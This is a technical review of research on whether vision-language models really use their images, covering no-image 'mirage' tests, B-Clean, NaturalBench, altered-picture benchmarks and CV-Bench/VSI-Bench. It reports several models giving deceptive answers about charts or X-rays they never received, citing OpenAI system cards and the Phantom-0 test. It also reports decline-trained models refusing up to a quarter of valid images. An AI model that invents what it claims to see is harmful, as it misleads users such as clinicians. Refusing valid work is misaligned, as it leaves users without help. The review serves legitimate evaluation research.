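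| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |

These nine scores average 63%, below the headline figure, and scores on the two medical benchmarks are no higher than on MMMU-Pro. The other three benchmarks, a set of yes/no radiology questions called VQA-RAD and two video tests, must therefore have raised the headline figure, perhaps along with Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also state that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this twice. On MicroVQA it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The averages may come from different runs than the counts.

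The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested LLaVA, an open model, on 300 yes/no questions, half of which had the answer "yes". LLaVA scored 94% with the images. Without them it answered "no" every time and scored 50%, which gives a mirage score of 53% even though it got nothing from the text. Blind guessing scores 50% on a balanced yes/no test, so the images can add at most another 50 points. The claim that the images add less than the model scores without them will therefore hold on such tests, however well the model sees.

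Chance accuracy on MMMU-Pro depends on the number of answer options. Asadi and colleagues describe it as a four-option test, but the standard version has ten, so they may have used the four-option version or described the test wrongly. Subtracting chance accuracy from both of GPT-5.1's scores lowers its mirage score from 63% to 45% with four options, or to 56% with ten.

Even so, 45–50% accuracy without images is far above chance under either format, so models released a year after MMMU-Pro could answer many of the questions that its text-only filter had kept.

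The average also depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. The 70–80% figure comes from six tests, whereas Fu and colleagues' results for eight open models on nine benchmarks correspond to mirage scores of only about 26–32%.

### Why an unmentioned gap gives higher scores

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark makers usually force a model to choose an answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues tested whether it matters if the model is told the image is missing. They ran GPT-5.1 without images on MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM in two modes. The mirage-mode prompt did not mention the missing image. The guess-mode prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason.

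GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in guess mode in five, and the same in two. If the modes were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

The researchers suggest that a model works conservatively from obvious clues in the question when it treats its answer as a guess. When it proceeds as if it had the image, it also draws on less visible patterns, such as which findings usually go with a certain kind of question, and then describes a picture that fits. This is plausible because both runs contained the same facts about the question. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images also rose when the prompt named the dataset the questions came from, which suggests that familiarity with the benchmarks plays a part.

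A filter that relies on forced guessing, such as MMMU-Pro's, would therefore miss questions that a model can answer without the image under normal test conditions. The size of the problem is less certain, because the comparison covered only one model, and the added sentence both told the model that the image was missing and asked for a guess and a written reason. Either request could have shortened or redirected the model's reasoning.

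The prompts in mirage mode also told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer". A model that follows this instruction cannot report that the image is missing. Its accuracy shows what it can get from the text, but the fact that it answers is not evidence that it believes it has seen a picture. Phantom-0 is better evidence of that, because its questions imposed no answer format.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

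Researchers can also deliberately train a language model to pick up the patterns in a benchmark's questions and answers. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies, and most of the questions are public so that developers can train on them. Asadi and colleagues removed the X-rays from 100,000 of the public training questions and trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the questions and answers alone. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the benchmark.

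On test questions kept out of training, this model scored higher than every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also explained its answers, and the researchers could not tell some of these explanations apart from the reference explanations.

The result seriously weakens ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays, because a program that has never processed an image can get the best score. It does not show that the leading models answered in the same way. Neither those models nor the radiologists had trained on 100,000 of ReXVQA's questions, as this program had. Asadi and colleagues do not report training a multimodal model on the same questions with the X-rays included, which would have shown how much the images add for a model that already knows the benchmark's patterns.

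### B-Clean

The study proposes a method called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images, in mirage mode. The tester then removes every question that at least one model got right and compares the models on the rest with the images restored. In an optional step, which the researchers skipped, a text-only model learns the benchmark's patterns and the tester also removes the questions it can answer.

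They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks, using the three models in the table above. Each cell gives the model's accuracy with images, before and after the cleaning:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
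| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Lucky guesses could account for much of the three-quarters loss, so it doesn't prove that the removed questions never needed the image. Suppose every question on a four-option test needs its picture, and three models guess independently without it. The chance that all three are wrong is (3/4)³ = 27/64, or 42%, so B-Clean would remove the other 58% of a sound benchmark. Five-option questions, as in MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, would lose 49%, and the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro about 34%. Each additional model removes more, and ten guessers would leave less than 6% of a four-option test.

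The actual no-image scores on MMMU-Pro give a rough estimate of how many questions were removed because of lucky guesses. The three models averaged 47.4%. If they all knew the answers to the same questions from the text and guessed on the rest, then with four options they knew about 30% of the answers. B-Clean would remove those questions, plus about 40% of the benchmark's questions that did need the image but were guessed correctly. With ten options, the models would have known about 40%, and lucky guesses would account for about another 20%. Both totals fall short of the 75% actually removed, probably because the models knew the answers to partly different questions. The results therefore don't show whether most of the removed questions needed their images.

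The MicroVQA results look even more like guesswork. B-Clean removed 77% of the benchmark, close to the 79% it would have removed if the questions each model got right were unrelated to those the others got right. A question whose wording reveals the answer should reveal it to all three models, so there were probably few such questions. Yet the models scored 32–45%, where blind guessing would give about 20%. Both results would make sense if the wording usually let a model rule out some options and guess among the rest.

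MMGist's first filter has the same aim but is much less sensitive to luck, because one correct answer is not enough to remove a question.

### What the models could still see

On the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the three models scored between 67% and 73% with the images. All three had failed every one of these questions without them. A second run without images would get a few right by chance, but guessing would give only about 25% even with four options. The models therefore got most of these correct answers from the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well on the questions B-Clean kept and those it removed. GPT-5.1 scored about 79% on the removed questions and 67% on those it kept.

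This is strong evidence that models of late 2025 can see, and it comes from the study that did most to cast doubt on that ability. Asadi and colleagues argue that an ordinary benchmark score cannot show whether a model used the image. They write that they are not claiming that models never use images, or that all high scores are invalid.

The sharp drop on MicroVQA is harder to interpret. The scores of 15–23% are about what guessing gives, but this may not mean that the models cannot read microscope images. Gemini 3 Pro got 467 of the removed questions wrong without images, and answered at least 70% of these correctly with them. Its accuracy was only 23% on the remaining questions, which no model had answered correctly without images, so these must differ in some way from the removed ones.

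The remaining questions may have a higher share of faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, models that know the right answer get no credit with or without the image, so B-Clean keeps the question. If 5% of MicroVQA's keys were wrong, for example, as many as 52 of the 240 remaining questions could be faulty. B-Clean also tends to keep questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer and questions that are too hard for any current model. A low score on the remaining questions can therefore reflect any of these problems as well as poor visual perception.

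The rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the researchers see as a sign that answers without the image had inflated the original scores. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, and only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched places. Those two finished 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro, or about five questions, and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM. Such small gaps could easily reverse with another set of questions. It is more notable that GPT-5.1 lost the eight-point lead it had held over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full MMMU-Pro.

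Asadi and colleagues warn against treating B-Clean scores as absolute. The remaining questions depend on which models were used in the cleaning, so other models cannot be added to the comparison later.

### When models do decline

Other tests have found that models nearly always decline to answer when the picture is missing. Croteau and Heffernan, in *Seeing Is Solving*, gave six models 376 middle-school mathematics problems that cannot be solved without their figures. Each model tried every problem three times with the figure and three times without. Without it, the models declined in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts and answered correctly in at most 2.7%. OpenAI's o4-mini was correct in 650 of 1,128 attempts with the figures and 30 of 1,128 without them, a mirage score of under 5%.

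The format made declining easy because every reply had to include a field stating whether the problem was solvable. Some models also declined when the figure was there. Grok 4, made by xAI, did so in about 32% of attempts. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't always show that a model has checked for the image.

OpenAI's o3 declined 97.6% of the time in that study. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 gave deceptive replies in 87% of cases when OpenAI tested it on questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. The figure for GPT-5 with reasoning was 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were impossible because something was missing, such as an image, and rewarded it for admitting this. GPT-5 still described a clear chest X-ray and a kidney slide in the Phantom-0 test, so the training did not carry over to every kind of question.

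According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1 gave deceptive answers to about 34% of questions about charts that were never supplied, and GPT-5.2 to 88.8%. Part of the increase came from prompts with strict format rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer. When OpenAI relaxed those rules, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 54%, while GPT-5.1's did not change. A model that follows instructions more strictly may be more likely to invent an answer when the instructions don't let it say that the image is missing.

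More recent models still have trouble noticing that part of a picture is gone. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) contains 452 images with an essential part of the subject erased. Nine models had to say whether that part was visible. They answered correctly for 94.2–99.8% of the original pictures, but for only 39.6–70.1% of the edited ones. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 46.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best, 70.1%. Human annotators reached 97.6%. These errors are not mirages in the strict sense, because the models did receive an image, but the models again reported what such a picture would normally contain.

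### Training that never includes a missing image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train multimodal models. During training, a model receives an image and a question, and its loss, or penalty, is larger the less probability it gave to the correct answer. If *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, a model that ignores the image can do almost as well as one that uses it:

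extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The formula compares the uncertainty about the answer given only the question with the uncertainty given both the question and the image. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes/no question, but 90% of the answers are "yes". A model that ignores the image then has an average penalty of only 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Ignoring the image therefore hurts a model less when the answers are easier to predict from the text.

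This alone does not explain mirages, because even a small penalty gives the model some reason to use the image. The second part of the argument, that ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, is more convincing, because it means nothing in training teaches the model what to do then. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it fills in the image that the question makes most likely and answers from that. This would also explain why invented medical images tend to show disease. People usually collect and ask about images because there is something to see in them.

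The researchers tested their account by changing the training. They showed the model each question four times, with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (another patient's X-ray, for example) and a wrong image of a different kind. In the last three cases the correct response was to decline. They trained ten open models this way, some of them several times, which produced 15 trained versions. Before the training, the models answered 45.0–88.2% of questions with blank or wrong images as if they had the right one. Afterwards they did so for 2.9–18.1%. Mirages with blank images disappeared, and most of those that remained involved wrong images of the same kind.

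Training on general refusals, without the altered images, had no such effect. Neither did a method that only rewarded the model for telling right images from wrong ones. This supports the idea that the gap in the training data is the main cause. The new behavior also carried over to MMStar, which the models had not trained on. The mirage rate there fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the right images changed by at most one point.

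After this training, the models sometimes declined to answer even when the image was fine. They did so in 3.5% to 25.0% of cases across four training runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. A tool that rejects a quarter of valid X-rays would be hard to use, and a developer would not know in advance which rate a given run would produce.

### Looking for mirages inside a model

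All the tests so far remove or change the image. Even with the right image, a model might answer from the text and describe details it did not use, and its reply would look the same as one based on the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input.

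The researchers asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the model's reply to the version with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "not mirage-like" if it objected to the missing image. They also reworded the questions slightly to find pairs with the same image and meaning but different labels. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's activations when the image was present.

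On the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give about 50%. A classifier that read only the words of the replies reached 62% and 59%. The activations therefore contained some information that the text did not, though the advantage was small on other benchmarks, such as MMMU-Pro, where the probe for Qwen scored 57.8% and the text classifier 54.8%. Probes that compared the activations with and without the image reached up to 97%, but the label depends partly on whether the model objected when the image was missing, and the activations from that run may simply reveal the objection.

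The labels are also uncertain. A model that guesses correctly from the text and then confirms its guess in the image would give the same answer with and without the image, and the researchers would label that answer mirage-like even though the model had used the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages occur either because the text is enough and the model ignores the visual side altogether, or because the text is not enough and the model builds something like a false image internally. GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the questions that led to mirage-like replies on VQA-RAD as ones a person would need the picture to answer, compared with only 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Better wording of the questions, or filters such as MMGist's, could remove the cases in which the text is enough, but would do little about the others.

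The researchers say their results are correlational and the two causes are a hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the suspect activations and checking whether the model then stops describing things that are not in the picture.

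## NaturalBench: one question, two images, two different answers

*NaturalBench* (Li et al., 2024) tests visual grounding with pairs of ordinary photographs, rather than by removing the images as the mirage study did. Each question comes with two similar photographs, and the correct answer for one is wrong for the other.

### The balanced pairs of VQA v2

VQA v2, the dataset that Goyal and colleagues built to counter guessing, already contained such pairs. For each question in the older dataset, a paid worker looked at 24 similar photographs and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A program that receives only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong.

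The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that was not yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the ten people who answered about the new photograph mostly gave the old answer.

After training on the old data, the winner of the 2016 VQA contest scored 60.4% on the old set and 54.2% on the balanced set. A program given only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. The question-only score stayed that high partly because VQA v2 scores each answer separately, so a program without the picture can still get one answer right in each pair.

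### How NaturalBench finds its photographs

Li and colleagues replaced most of the manual search with models. They started with Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. They used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a caption fits an image, to find about 2,000 pairs of photographs of similar scenes that both models matched with the wrong captions. People then discarded about 800 pairs in which one caption could describe both photographs.

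ChatGPT wrote two questions from the two captions of each remaining pair. One had the answer "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and the other had the reverse. Two people then answered each question from the photographs, and a question stayed only if they agreed. This step removed questions such as "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?", whose answer was "yes" for both photographs.

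The English part has 7,600 question-image pairs, including some from a second photograph collection with longer captions. About three quarters are yes/no questions, and the rest offer two options. Another 2,400 pairs are in Chinese or Hindi.

Many of the models that Li and colleagues tested, such as LLaVA-1.5, use a version of CLIP as their vision encoder. Photographs that confuse CLIP are probably unusually hard for these models, so their NaturalBench scores do not show how often they make mistakes on photographs in general.

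### Group accuracy and the chance level

Two photographs and two questions form a group with four answers:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Yes | No |
| Question 2 | No | Yes |

Question accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both photographs. Image accuracy is the share of photographs for which it answers both questions correctly. Group accuracy is the share of groups for which it gets all four answers right. Flipping a coin for each answer would get a whole group right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

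A model that ignores the photographs does even worse. It gives the same answer to a question for both photographs, so it gets exactly one of the two right. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its question accuracy and group accuracy are both zero.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to do well on NaturalBench from text alone. They first trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers from several older benchmarks and tested it on the other half. It scored far above chance, and on some benchmarks it matched a version of LLaVA-1.5 that had trained with the images. It could exploit uneven answer keys. Even in MMStar, "yes" is correct three times as often as "no". On NaturalBench, GPT-3.5 scored at chance after the same kind of training.

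### Results and what a repeated answer means

The 2024 paper found even the best models far behind people. Li and colleagues revised it in 2025, and the later version includes OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| | Single answers | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| o3 (2025) | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
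| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4V (2023) | 75.0% | 52.5% | 56.1% | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters (2023) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

Group accuracy magnifies differences in single-answer accuracy. People were 11 points ahead of o3 on single answers and 37 points ahead on groups, because a model that is right 86% of the time gets all four answers in a group right only about 55% of the time.

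Li and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to models that repeat an answer, such as "yes" or "B", regardless of the photograph. The scores show how often this happened, because a model choosing between two answers must have given the same one twice if it got exactly one photograph of a pair right. The share of such pairs is twice the difference between single-answer accuracy and question accuracy, which gives 59% for LLaVA-1.5, 34% for GPT-4o and 25% for o3.

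However, a model that looks at both photographs and misreads one also gives the same answer twice, so a repeated answer does not prove that the model ignored them. If GPT-4o's errors had been unrelated to one another, it would have repeated its answer on 30% of the pairs, and it actually did so on 34%. For o3 the expected figure is 24% and the actual figure is 25%. For LLaVA-1.5 they are 43% and 59%, so a fixed preference for one answer explains much more of its failure than of the other two models' failures. The comparison is rough because it treats all questions as equally hard.

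Another experiment shows that the models had often detected the difference between the photographs. The researchers compared the probability that a model gave each answer for the two photographs, then forced it to answer differently for each. GPT-4o's question accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Guessing gives 50% under this rule, so part of the rise is automatic. But LLaVA-1.5 usually did give "yes" a higher probability for the photograph where it was correct, though the difference was too small to change its answer. The correction requires both photographs, so it can't be used when someone asks about only one.

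As these results show, a paired test gives evidence of how often a model used the picture, which a no-image test cannot measure. If a model correctly gives different answers to the same question about two pictures, it either guessed or relied on some difference between them. That difference may not be the detail the question asks about, because two natural photographs differ in many ways. For example, a model could correctly answer whether a man is surfing by noticing that only one photograph contains water.

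Newer models do much better on another paired test, VisualFLIP, though three quarters of its pairs are computer-generated puzzles. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured a pair accuracy of 81.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 80.2% for Qwen3.6-Plus and 57.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had a collapse rate of 13.1%, so it usually failed by misreading an image rather than by repeating the same answer for both.

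### Familiar things with one feature changed

Researchers can avoid the many differences between two photographs by editing a single picture. In the experiment with the four-striped Adidas logo, Vo and colleagues changed one feature in pictures of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards. They also included optical illusions and grids with one odd cell. The five models' average accuracy of 17% includes 51% on the illusions, where guessing gives 50%. The models averaged about 11% on the other six kinds of picture, and 2% on animals with an extra leg.

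The information about the extra leg was probably available to the models. A simple classifier trained on the output of vision encoders counted the legs correctly 95% of the time, though it must have used other encoders, because those of the five models are not public. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%, so a familiar setting seems to prompt the usual answer. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures were difficult for them too.

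Alzahrani and colleagues had models count parts in pictures that people find easy. When an editor had removed a part, such as one of four legs, models still gave the usual number 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when the editor had added parts. Warning the models that some images might be altered, and telling them to count only what was visible, raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People scored about 98% with or without the warning.

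By 2026 the gap had closed for some models on some tests. *CDH-Bench* (2026) compares ordinary pictures with ones that contradict common sense, using yes/no and multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Ordinary, yes/no | Altered, yes/no | Ordinary, multiple choice | Altered, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 63.7% | 94.7% | 58.9% |

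Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on the altered pictures than on ordinary ones when the questions were yes/no, but seven points lower when they were multiple-choice. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Gemini on ordinary pictures, but its score fell by about 30 points or more on the altered ones in both formats. A benchmark of only ordinary pictures would have ranked GPT-5.4 above Gemini, the wrong order for anyone who needs to detect anomalies.

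Seeing the normal picture next to the altered one helps models only a little. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 15% of altered pictures when they were shown alone and 27% when the original was shown too. Most of its wrong answers still matched the usual count. Across five kinds of task, adding the original raised GPT-5's score by 7.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.7.

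Training on the right examples can weaken the habit, but the effect is narrow. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals. Both models' scores on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent.

### Hiding or replacing the object in question

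Researchers can also remove the object that a question asks about and leave the rest of the scene. *Seeing without Looking* did this for questions such as whether a photograph contains a baseball glove, choosing cases where the answer was "yes". In one version the researchers blacked out the object's exact shape, and in another the whole rectangle around it. They also used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated, which made "no" the correct answer in all 117 edited photographs. The table gives the share of "yes" answers:

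| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Answering "yes" when asked about a blacked-out object can be reasonable. A black shape with the outline of a glove, at the end of a baseball player's arm, is reasonable evidence of a glove. Replacing the object is a fairer test because nothing is left of it, yet the models still said "yes" in a third to two thirds of cases, apparently because they inferred the object from the scene around it.

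Plain accuracy on yes/no tests hides this behaviour. With three quarters of each picture blacked out, LLaVA-1.5 still scored 78%, down from 94%. It was right on 95% of the questions whose correct answer was "no", since it also answers "no" when the object is hidden. Its accuracy on the "yes" questions fell from 92% to 61%, a much larger drop than in the overall score.

### Different questions about the same image

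Another approach keeps the image fixed and changes the question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* pairs each of its 540 images with an original question from an existing benchmark and four new ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini based three of these on the original question, to varying degrees. It wrote the fourth from the image alone, so the wording could not carry over clues from the original.

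All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. The nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored highest on these questions, at 42.0%, ahead of much larger models.

The drop does not measure how much the models relied on the old wording, because the new questions also differ in content and are harder. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers for the hardest set, which suggests that many of these questions were difficult to settle even with the image. The test without images is better evidence of how much the models relied on wording. Even on the original questions, the smaller open models lost at least 34 points without the image, so those questions already depended heavily on it.

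The format of a question also affects a model's score. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions, then presented each option separately as a yes/no question. On a set of everyday photographs with descriptions that include negations, InternVL3.5-8B picked the right option 84.3% of the time, but its accuracy was 53.5% when the researchers combined its yes/no answers. The images and facts were the same in both formats, so choosing the best of several options must have been much easier than judging each one.

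### When text and image compete

Text can also make a model abandon an answer it had read correctly from the image. In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions whose answer is in either the image or an accompanying text, but never both. In one case, a painting shows a pink flag on a mast, and the caption describes the abduction of Helen without mentioning the flag. The researchers had a strong model answer each candidate question from the image alone, the text alone and both together, and dropped the three quarters that failed this check.

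Seven open models then answered the image questions with and without the irrelevant caption. The caption turned 3.4% of InternVL3-8B's correct answers into wrong ones, and 13.6% of LLaVA-1.5's. The average rate was higher for charts (11.3%) and medical scans (10.5%) than for photographs (6.8%). These rates overstate the loss of accuracy, because the caption also corrected some wrong answers.

An irrelevant image can also change a model's correct answers from text. On a harder set, it changed 8.8% of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers from text, while an irrelevant caption changed 5.3% of its correct answers from images. Models were generally more easily distracted when answering from whichever of the two they handled less well, so the common claim that multimodal models always favour text is too broad.

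A model's earlier answer can also interfere with how it reads a new picture. Zhu and colleagues showed models the second picture of each VisualFLIP pair in the same conversation as the first, rather than in a separate one. Qwen3.6-Plus's pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, and Grok 4.3's from 52.5% to 27.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed, and GPT-4o's improved by nearly eight points, perhaps because the model could compare the two pictures.

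## CV-Bench and VSI-Bench: where things are in space

MMBench and the other broad benchmarks contain few questions about where things are. In 2024, researchers at New York University released two benchmarks that test this, CV-Bench with single pictures and VSI-Bench with videos of rooms. A year later, some of the same researchers showed that a text-only model could learn to answer many of the questions in both.

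### The same models with vision on and off

CV-Bench came out of a comparison of vision encoders. In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained multimodal models with 23 different encoders and ran them on existing benchmarks with and without the images. On MMMU, MathVista, AI2D and the ScienceQA questions with pictures, the images raised the average score by less than five points, so benchmarks like these are of little use for choosing an encoder.

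Weak models probably explain part of the small gain, since some of the encoders had been trained for quite different tasks, such as outlining objects. But the same models did need the picture on some benchmarks in the comparison, such as MMVP, where they scored well below chance without it. MMVP has only about 300 questions, though, so a gap of a few points between two encoders could be luck. Tong and colleagues also found that such vision-heavy benchmarks did not cover depth at all.

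### How a program writes the questions

CV-Bench has 2,638 questions, which a program generated from existing image collections. People had already labelled the objects in these images, and the labels in one collection, Omni3D, include each object's position in three dimensions.

| Task | What the model must decide | Picture collections | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | Whether one object is left or right of another, or above or below it | ADE20K, COCO | 650 |
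| Counting | How many objects of a kind there are | ADE20K, COCO | 788 |
| Depth order | Which of two objects is closer to the camera | Omni3D | 600 |
| Relative distance | Which of two objects is closer to a third | Omni3D | 600 |

For a depth question, the program found a picture with two different kinds of object and drew a coloured box around each. It then put their names into a template and worked out the answer from the labels. An object counted as closer only if its farthest corner was nearer to the camera than the other object's nearest corner by a set margin, which excluded pairs at similar depths. For a counting question, the answer choices were the correct number and others near it, such as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 when the answer was 4. People then read every question and removed the unclear or wrong ones.

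Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, used templates for VSI-Bench too. It has 5,130 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come from collections that include a 3D scan of each room. The examples in the table are all about the same room:

| Task | Example | Form of the answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | How long is the sofa's longest side? | Number (282 cm) | 953 |
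| Absolute distance | How far is the kettle from the suitcase? | Number (1.8 m) | 834 |
| Relative distance | Which of four objects is closest to the shoe rack? | Options | 710 |
| Relative direction | If I stand by the sofa and face the suitcase, where is the microwave? | Options | 968 |
| Order of appearance | In what order do the microwave, sofa, trash can and pillow first appear? | Options | 618 |
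| Counting | How many bookshelves are there? | Number (2) | 565 |
| Room size | How large is the room? | Number (54.1 m²) | 288 |
| Route | Which way must a robot turn on the way from the door to the power strip? | Options | 194 |

People wrote VSI-Bench's route questions, and a program wrote the rest. The program measures the distance between the kettle and the suitcase by sampling points inside each object's box in the scan and finding the smallest distance between the two sets of points. It also discards questions with near-ties, such as relative distance questions where the distances for two options are within 15 cm of each other, or within 30 cm in rooms larger than 40 square metres.

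These tasks test an ability that a single picture cannot, because the kettle and the suitcase may never be in view together and the model has to work out their positions from different moments of the video.

### Partial credit for near misses

Nobody can read a sofa's length off a video to the centimetre, so VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numbers. The score, called mean relative accuracy, checks an answer against ten limits on the relative error:

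relative error = |answer − true value| ÷ true value

The limits run from 50% down to 5% in steps of five percentage points, and the score is the share of limits that the error stays under. An answer of 250 cm for the 282 cm sofa is off by 11%, which is under eight of the ten limits, so it scores 0.8.

People scored 79% on a sample of 400 VSI-Bench questions, with unlimited time and replays of the videos. This was 33 points higher than the best model of 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. People scored between 94% and 100% on questions about layout and order of appearance. They were much less exact at estimating sizes and distances, and their lead over the model was far smaller on those questions.

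GPT-4o scored 34.0% on the full VSI-Bench, the same as a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Seven of the twelve open models scored lower. GPT-4o scored 14.5% without the video, so it did use the video. The program has a large advantage because it relies on which answers are common in the benchmark, information that a model that has never seen the answers lacks.

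Yang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark the objects in each room on a ten-by-ten grid. For objects close together, the distance on its map was right to within one square 64% of the time. This figure fell steadily as objects got farther apart, reaching zero for the most distant pairs. The model seems to have built several small maps of parts of the room rather than one map of the whole. Telling it to think step by step lowered its average score by about four points.

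### Training a text-only model on the test

An ordinary no-image run measures what a model can already answer from the text. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured what a model could learn to answer from the text, in a paper that they revised in 2026. Their procedure, the test-set stress-test, has four steps:

1. Divide the benchmark's questions at random into five parts.
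2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers of four parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth one, and compare the result with the score of the same model before training.

For multiple-choice questions the score is the average probability that the model gave to the correct option, and for numbers it is mean relative accuracy. The last column is ordinary accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with the others:

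| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple-choice part) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

After training, the text-only model scored higher on VSI-Bench than GPT-4o did in 2024 with the videos. It had not memorised particular rooms, because the gain was still 17.0 points when the researchers kept all questions about one room in the same part of the data.

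CV-Bench would have passed an ordinary no-image test, since GPT-4o without the images scored only three points above the 41.8% expected from random guessing. The filtered MMStar works as a control. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to chance on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

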